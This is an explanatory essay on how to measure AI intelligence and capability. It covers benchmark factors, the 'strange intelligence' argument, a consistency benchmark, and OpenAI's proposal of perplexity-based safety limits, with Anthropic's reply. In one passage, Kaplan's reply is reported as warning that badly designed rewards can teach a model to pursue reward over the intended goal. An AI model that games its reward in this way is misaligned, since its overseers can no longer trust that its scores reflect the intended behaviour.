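A common factor can still be useful for forecasting, whatever explains it. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used the main component shared by several benchmarks as one of their intermediate measures for predicting how well models would work as agents. A forecaster doesn't need to know whether that component reflects one ability, many overlapping ones or bigger training runs, as long as whatever produced the correlations continues.

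This fails most clearly in comparisons between people and computers. Multiplying two six-digit numbers is hard for most people and easy for a computer, while counting the mugs in a photograph can be the other way round. The formula needs a single list of difficulties, but no single list fits both.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think the search for a single scale is mistaken. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence as a capacity to achieve goals in environments, but they doubt that anyone can add up the results fairly, because there are very many kinds of goal and environment and they see no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight them. For any formula that produces a score, there is another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different result.

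As with the two taxi drivers, changing the weights can reverse a ranking. A language model might beat a person if mathematics has the most weight but lose if vision does. It is reasonable to count vision, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that picking out objects in a cluttered scene takes very complex processing, and that leaving it out would omit a large part of most people's thinking.

They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman skill in some areas and surprising errors in others, even within one field. On this view, a high IQ score doesn't show that a language model is generally intelligent, because the abilities that accompany skill at the test's puzzles in people may not accompany it in a machine. A ridiculous mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence either. Image classifiers can confuse objects that no person would,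 but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as evidence against their general intelligence.

The argument is strongest against a scale meant for every possible mind, where it raises the same problem as reference machines do, without the mathematics. It is weaker against an index for language models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses much information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated, but across generations of language models the correlations are strong. If one model is at least as good as another at everything, it ranks at least as high under any weights. When two models have different strengths, as leading models from rival companies often do, their order can depend on the weights.

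Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the terms "narrow AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" altogether. The argument doesn't seem to require going that far. They accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure, and a rough ordering of that kind can be valid even if no exact score is.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that researchers at Google used to test for these surprising errors. It tests whether models can get simple things right every time, while most new benchmarks measure how hard a problem a model can solve.

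The exam has 544 questions in 20 categories, arranged in families of four close variants. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each family started with a seed question that had to test a single skill, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The seed question also had to be easy to explain, easy for an ordinary person to answer, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

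Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on families of question variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, and with repeated tries they succeeded at least once in every family. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8 per cent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4. Kelly and colleagues call what a model can do at least once its ceiling, and what it does reliably its floor. The gap between the two ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models.

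An imperfect score inevitably falls somewhat when a model must get several answers in a row right. If a model has an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each answer right, it gets four in a row right 89 per cent of the time and sixteen in a row 61 per cent. The fall is smaller if the errors keep occurring on the same questions. A single-try score of 97 per cent doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or concentrated.

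In the exam, 73 per cent of wrong answers came from visual perception. Longer reasoning helped far less with those questions than with text and symbols, just as a person who has misread a sign can't correct the mistake by thinking longer about the wrong letters. More computation raised the scores where the model already had the information it needed.

The benchmark uses questions that at least one model had already failed, so the results don't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general. The standard is also stricter than ordinary human performance, because a question qualified if a majority of people could answer it. But the selection is fair for the purpose, since questions that every model always answers correctly wouldn't help locate the floor.

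### Best, average and worst results

Any of three models can rank first, depending on how we combine the same results. In this invented example, each model has a success rate on four tasks.

| Model | Four success rates | Best | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100, 60, 60, 60 | **100** | 70 | 60 |
| Y | 90, 90, 90, 50 | 90 | **80** | 50 |
| Z | 75, 75, 75, 75 | 75 | 75 | **75** |

X has the highest maximum score, Y the highest average and Z the highest minimum. Universal intelligence and most benchmarks use an average, but there is no general reason to define intelligence by the average rather than by the maximum or minimum.

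Which measure is most useful depends on whether mistakes can be caught. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can catch them automatically. A model that finds a proof in 5 per cent of attempts has a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one in 100 independent attempts, and the 95 or so failures waste only computation. But a model that carries out a 100-step job unchecked, and gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, finishes without an error only about 5 per cent of the time. The first model has a much lower average success rate, but it is far more likely to end up with a correct result.

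This is why the same models can prove famous theorems and still be risky to put in charge of an office's payments. People also consider both best performance and reliability when judging each other. We remember a mathematician for their best theorem and forget the failed attempts, but we give a surgeon no credit for a brilliant operation if one in ten goes badly wrong.

### Predicting text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that needs no list of tasks. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Language models learn during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model gives a probability to each possible token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities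 it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

$$\log \text{perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, its log-perplexity, using natural logarithms, is about 0.92 and its perplexity is about 2.5. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, so this measure descends from Mahoney's proposal to use text compression as a test of intelligence.

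OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on its internal code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki expects further abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

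Unlike benchmarks, the measure doesn't become obsolete. But Pachocki admits that nobody could have foreseen which abilities would arrive at which loss, so the loss tracks progress but doesn't indicate what a model can do. The lowest possible loss is also unknown, because some of any text is unpredictable. If the minimum were 0.6, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half the avoidable error, although the loss itself would fall by only about a tenth.

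Comparisons between developers are harder still, since each uses its own data and its own way of dividing text into tokens. If one system uses a single token for text that another splits into two, its loss per token can be twice as high even though its predictions are equally good. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises this concern even about OpenAI's own figures, because the company changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers said that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief said that laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable.

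Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects mainly that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

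| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss but differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Pachocki had already conceded that reasoning at length greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity, and Kaplan's figures show how large a difference in ability loss can miss.

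Kaplan also objects to using loss as a limit because he thinks developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue reward instead of the intended goal. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites another objection from the same reply, that developers could use the time below the limit to find better training methods. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's view that two companies' loss curves can be compared in shape but not in height.

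Chen's two requirements for intelligence are accurate prediction and benefit from the prediction, and perplexity measures only the first. GPT-4.5 predicted better than o3, but o3 benefited more from its predictions, partly by using far more computation on each answer.

### Similar tasks and hidden costs

A capability index best predicts performance on tasks that resemble its benchmarks. It also predicts performance on other tasks to some extent, since models that did well on Hernández-Orallo's letter series also tended to score high on Epoch's index. For a job that depends on one skill, a narrower score is usually better, and Epoch publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. A highly specialised model may get a low general score and still be the best choice in its field, as Deep Blue would have been for chess.

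The index doesn't show method either. Epoch acknowledges that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate some models.

The index also doesn't account for how much computation a model uses. Aigazine reports that since a change in 2026 the index has taken each model's best result across all its settings, including different amounts of reasoning. Given ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, o3's improvement on that benchmark from extra computation is equivalent to nearly 4 points of capability, or more than three months of progress at the recent rate. Someone who saw only the higher score could not tell that those points came from the same model thinking for longer.
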